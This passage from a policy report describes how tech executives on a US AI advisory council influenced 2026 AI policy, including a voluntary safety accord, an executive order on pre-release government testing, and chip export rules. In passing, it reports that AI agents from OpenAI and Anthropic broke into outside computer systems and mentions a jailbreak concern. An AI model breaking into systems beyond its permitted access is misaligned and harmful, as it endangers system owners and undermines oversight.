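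Without waiting for the report, members of the task force met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX on 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January. Some of those controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is close to the third subject of the council's report.

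If the companies keep to these dates, the council may review measures that the companies have already adopted. Three of the six (Google, Meta and Nvidia) have a founder or chief executive on the council. Those members would then have a reason to call the measures adequate, because finding them inadequate could lead to new costs for their companies.

A report in February would also reach a Democratic-controlled Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, is seeking to chair it and has promised to focus on what she calls the administration's "politicization" of science, according to AIP. As chair, she could ask who wrote the biosecurity section.

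## How have the members influenced AI policy outside the council?

The council has given no advice yet, but Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and David Sacks have influenced AI policy by talking directly to President Trump or his officials. Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the safety accord that AI companies signed in September 2026. Sacks helped delay an executive order on the morning Trump was due to sign it, and Huang bargained with Trump over chip sales to China. They have also lost some arguments, and several executives without a council seat have had similar access.

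### The September accord

In the summer of 2026 the White House was considering a national AI regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on FINRA, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. His proposed regulator would assess the most advanced models before companies released them widely.

Trump phoned Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August, and Zuckerberg raised objections to Trump's plan for an AI regulator, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which cites Business Insider. Zuckerberg argued that the people running the regulator should share Trump's preference for light oversight, but he did not ask Trump to drop the plan.

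Sacks wanted a voluntary industry body like the Motion Picture Association, which rates films. He said on his podcast that a regulator like FINRA would leave AI models "lined up in a queue" for approval. Industry would run the regulator under either plan, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, so the dispute was about how strict self-regulation should be. A draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation circulated inside the administration but made little progress, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

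The idea for the accord came from a conversation at a state dinner for Xi Jinping in late September, Gold reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026). Zuckerberg was sitting next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles the executives could bring to their next meeting with Trump. According to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg sent the other executives a draft before that meeting, a White House lunch on 29 September, and Huang helped win their support.

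The evidence for Zuckerberg's role is fairly strong. Gold had one source and confirmed the story with two others, and five people familiar with the meeting then described Zuckerberg to Politico as the accord's chief architect. All the sources were anonymous, and Gold and Politico may have spoken to some of the same people. But their accounts agree, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped to shape the text.

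Thirty-one people had confirmed they would attend the lunch, which Trump and Johnson hosted. *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists three council members, Zuckerberg, Huang and Lisa Su, as well as Sacks. The guests without a council seat included Elon Musk, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, represented the company because Sam Altman was at its annual conference in San Francisco. Trump's seating chart put Huang on his right and Musk on his left.

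The companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that asks AI developers for four layers of safety controls. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg said these included strong internal controls and several layers of auditing, with each company's board reviewing the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties or timeline. Trump called it "morally binding", and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes him comparing it to a constitution.

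The signers include Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Nadella and Bezos attended the lunch. The signers accepted some deadlines in December, but only after meeting the government's AI task force.

A voluntary accord suited both Meta, which had distanced itself from calls to slow down AI development, and Trump, who had promised earlier on the day of the lunch never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Johnson also opposed heavy regulation. Trump would therefore probably have chosen some kind of voluntary pledge without Zuckerberg, especially after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside computer systems, which increased the pressure on the president to act. Zuckerberg's main contribution was to write a text that rival companies would sign.

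The accord also didn't settle the argument about a regulator. Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion". *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation after all.

### The order on reviewing new models

Sacks had a more visible effect on Executive Order 14409, which lets the government examine powerful AI models before their release. Officials drafted it after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited who could use it. Under the draft, companies could volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release.

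Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May 2026 but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand, while some invited executives were on their way to Washington. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

Sacks had left his post as AI adviser in March, but officials, including his council co-chair Michael Kratsios, still briefed him on the draft order. Sacks at first indicated he could accept it. On Wednesday night he began warning that a later administration could make the voluntary reviews compulsory, and on Thursday morning he phoned Trump without telling even his own staff, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which summarises reports by Politico and *The Washington Post*.

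Accounts conflict over what Zuckerberg and Musk did. Semafor reported that they and Sacks persuaded the White House to call off the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) says all three spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But Musk wrote that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Trump may have postponed the signing after talking to Sacks and shelved the draft after talking to the other two, which would partly explain the conflicting accounts. Sacks' role is clearer, because several outlets describe his call and neither denial concerns him.

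Trump had other reasons to cancel. One of Axios's sources said the main reason was that he "just hates regulation". According to Gizmodo, Politico also reported that the top chief executives could not come to the ceremony and would have sent more junior people. The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the voluntary reviews, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, and some in the industry questioned why the Treasury Department should have a leading role.

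Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, 12 days later. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had brought the order back despite Sacks's initial resistance, with help from Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Sacks joined the decisive White House meeting by phone. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had also told the administration that it could not put off an order forever.

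In Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), a source credits Sacks with the final text's shorter testing period of 30 days, voluntary framework and limit to advanced models. But the draft that leaked in May was already voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing, so Sacks didn't add the voluntary framework, though he may have protected it from officials who wanted something stricter. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the final text "nearly identical" to that draft.

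The main change shortened the testing period by 60 days, which was valuable to companies that release new models every few months. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the final text in the Federal Register, gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other "trusted partners". WIRED describes the period as 30 days before public release, but public release could come later than the release to trusted partners.

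Industry did not get everything it wanted. The Treasury kept an important role, leading a new clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that agencies with more technical expertise have only consulting roles. The order also gives Kratsios, as the president's science adviser, a say in which models are powerful enough to qualify for review.

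Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) remarked in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that even an executive order so deferential to the industry could not survive a few last-minute calls. Trump later revived the order in a weaker form, perhaps partly because of public opinion. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the poll, so the wording may have favoured that answer. But more than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, had also signed a letter asking him to require testing.

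Companies with and without council seats then helped work out the details. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a meeting in Washington on 4 August to review the draft framework, and that the White House did not plan to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether any company got the terms it wanted.

### Chip exports

Huang's influence on export policy began before he joined the council. He attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club and accompanied Trump on state visits to the Middle East and the United Kingdom, according to the Revolving Door Project. In May 2025, Trump announced that the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, and during his visit to the region Nvidia agreed to sell chips to Saudi Arabia.

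The arrangements for China are easy to confuse because they involved different chips and percentages:

| Date | Main chips | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 | Licences in return for 15% of the revenue from sales in China |
| December 2025 | Nvidia's H200 | Trump says he will allow sales to approved customers if the government gets 25% |
| January 2026 | The H200 and similar chips | Officials review each application, and a 25% tariff applies as the chips pass through the United States |

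The Revolving Door Project gives the wrong date for the H200 arrangement, probably because it confused the arrangement with the August deal, which covered the much weaker H20. By January the government was collecting its money through an import tariff, probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The H20 deal is the best evidence that Huang personally changed a policy. The government had stopped sales of the chip in April 2025 by requiring a licence. Huang met Trump in July, and a few days later Nvidia said the government would grant the licences. Trump told reporters in August that he had asked for 20% of the revenue and Huang had negotiated him down to 15%. Although Trump likes to tell stories about his deals, this account matches the final figure.

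The H200 decision is harder to attribute. Huang discussed export controls with Trump in Washington on 3 December 2025, and Trump announced the sales five days later. But Trump also wanted to keep the trade truce he had agreed with Xi that autumn. Sacks, who was still a government official, had argued that China would remain more dependent on American technology if it could buy American chips. The sales would also bring in money for the government. Huang made similar arguments, so his influence is difficult to separate from these other factors.

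A stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Some Chinese companies had been using Nvidia's chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The US government now requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia could lose sales to data centres that had planned to serve those customers.

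The rule took effect a week after Huang resigned from Nvidia and four days before the board reinstated him. His absence may have made it easier for the government to act, but officials usually spend months preparing export rules. Congress was also considering its own limits on remote use, so the administration may have wanted to act first. Whatever the reason, Huang's council seat and earlier access to Trump did not protect Nvidia from the rule.

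### State AI laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which targets state AI laws, on 11 December 2025, eight days after Huang urged lawmakers not to let states regulate AI. The Revolving Door Project presents these events together as an example of what Nvidia can gain from influencing the administration. But the timing alone is weak evidence of influence, because Trump was already planning the order.

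A draft of the order had leaked in November, about two weeks before Huang spoke. Earlier in 2025, Republicans in Congress had also tried to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the measure from a budget bill. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), refers to an earlier AI order that Trump signed in January 2025, three days after taking office.

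Many others in the industry also wanted a single national standard. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had all argued against a patchwork of state laws, so Trump would have heard the same view without Huang. Sacks is much more likely to have influenced the order, since he helped to shape it as Trump's AI adviser.

There is no public evidence that the draft changed after Huang spoke, and no official has publicly credited him with persuading Trump. Either would be stronger evidence for his role. The order helped several companies that later got a representative on the council, but that shows only that they had an interest in it.

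### Decisions against members' companies

The FTC lost its antitrust case against Meta and appealed in January 2026. Its chairman was open to dropping the case if Trump ordered it, so Trump either chose not to intervene or was never persuaded to.

The appeal came two months before Zuckerberg joined the council, so it isn't evidence of whether a seat would have helped him. But dropping the case would have been an obvious favour if Trump had simply been rewarding friendly executives.

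The new chip rule is a better test, because it took effect while Huang was a member. Executive Order 14409 is a partial defeat for Sacks, who was already co-chair when Wiles and Bessent revived it. In both cases, officials had national security reasons to overrule a company or an adviser. The members have generally done better when they asked Trump for lighter rules, which he already favoured, than when they had to overcome his officials' security concerns.

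These defeats are easier to see than some of the victories, because the public learns when the government issues a rule but may never hear about one that officials abandoned after a phone call. The cancelled signing in May became public mainly because the White House had already invited guests.

### What a council seat adds

Sergey Brin of Google sits on the council and Pichai does not, but Pichai was the one on the guest list for the September lunch. Both men dined with Trump at Mar-a-Lago in December 2024, more than a year before the appointments. As chief executive, Pichai can speak for Google without a council seat.

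Musk has no seat either, but he sat beside Trump at the lunch, and journalists reported that he helped stop the order in May. He denies that, but he doesn't deny that Trump spoke to him about the order the same day. Sacks also cited Musk's support for his preferred kind of AI regulator.

Altman's OpenAI has done well without a seat on the council. It supported the May order, and Trump signed a similar one in June. Semafor reported that the White House had cleared OpenAI to seek state AI regulation, even though Trump had ordered a campaign against state AI laws. Amodei had a private dinner with Trump two days before the September lunch, although he had been one of the most prominent advocates of a slowdown.

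Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is not on the council but may have had a more dramatic effect than any member. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, reports that Anthropic had to shut both models down for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department did not fully lift the restrictions until 30 June.

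*Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reports that a phone call from Jassy and a concern about a jailbreak apparently prompted the order. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so Jassy had no obvious reason to want Anthropic's models offline. He may only have reported a security problem, but his call seems to have reached officials who could act on it within days.

The order against Anthropic is weak evidence that companies without a seat are more vulnerable. Officials were worried about models from Anthropic and OpenAI because the models were unusually capable, particularly at hacking. OpenAI also limited access to a new model that month after talks with the administration. There is no sign that the government spared a comparable model from Meta or Google because of the council.

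Most council members don't appear in these episodes. Reports describe Zuckerberg and Huang shaping policy, and Su was on the list for the September lunch, but no similar role is reported for the other ten. Zuckerberg and Huang run two of the world's most valuable technology companies and had Trump's attention before he appointed them. He probably chose them partly because he already listened to them, so their influence since March is weak evidence that joining the council made them influential.

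The council may have helped Sacks more. After he left his White House post, serving as co-chair was his main formal link to the administration and gave officials a reason to keep him informed about AI policy. They may have briefed him on the May order for that reason, or because Trump still took his calls.
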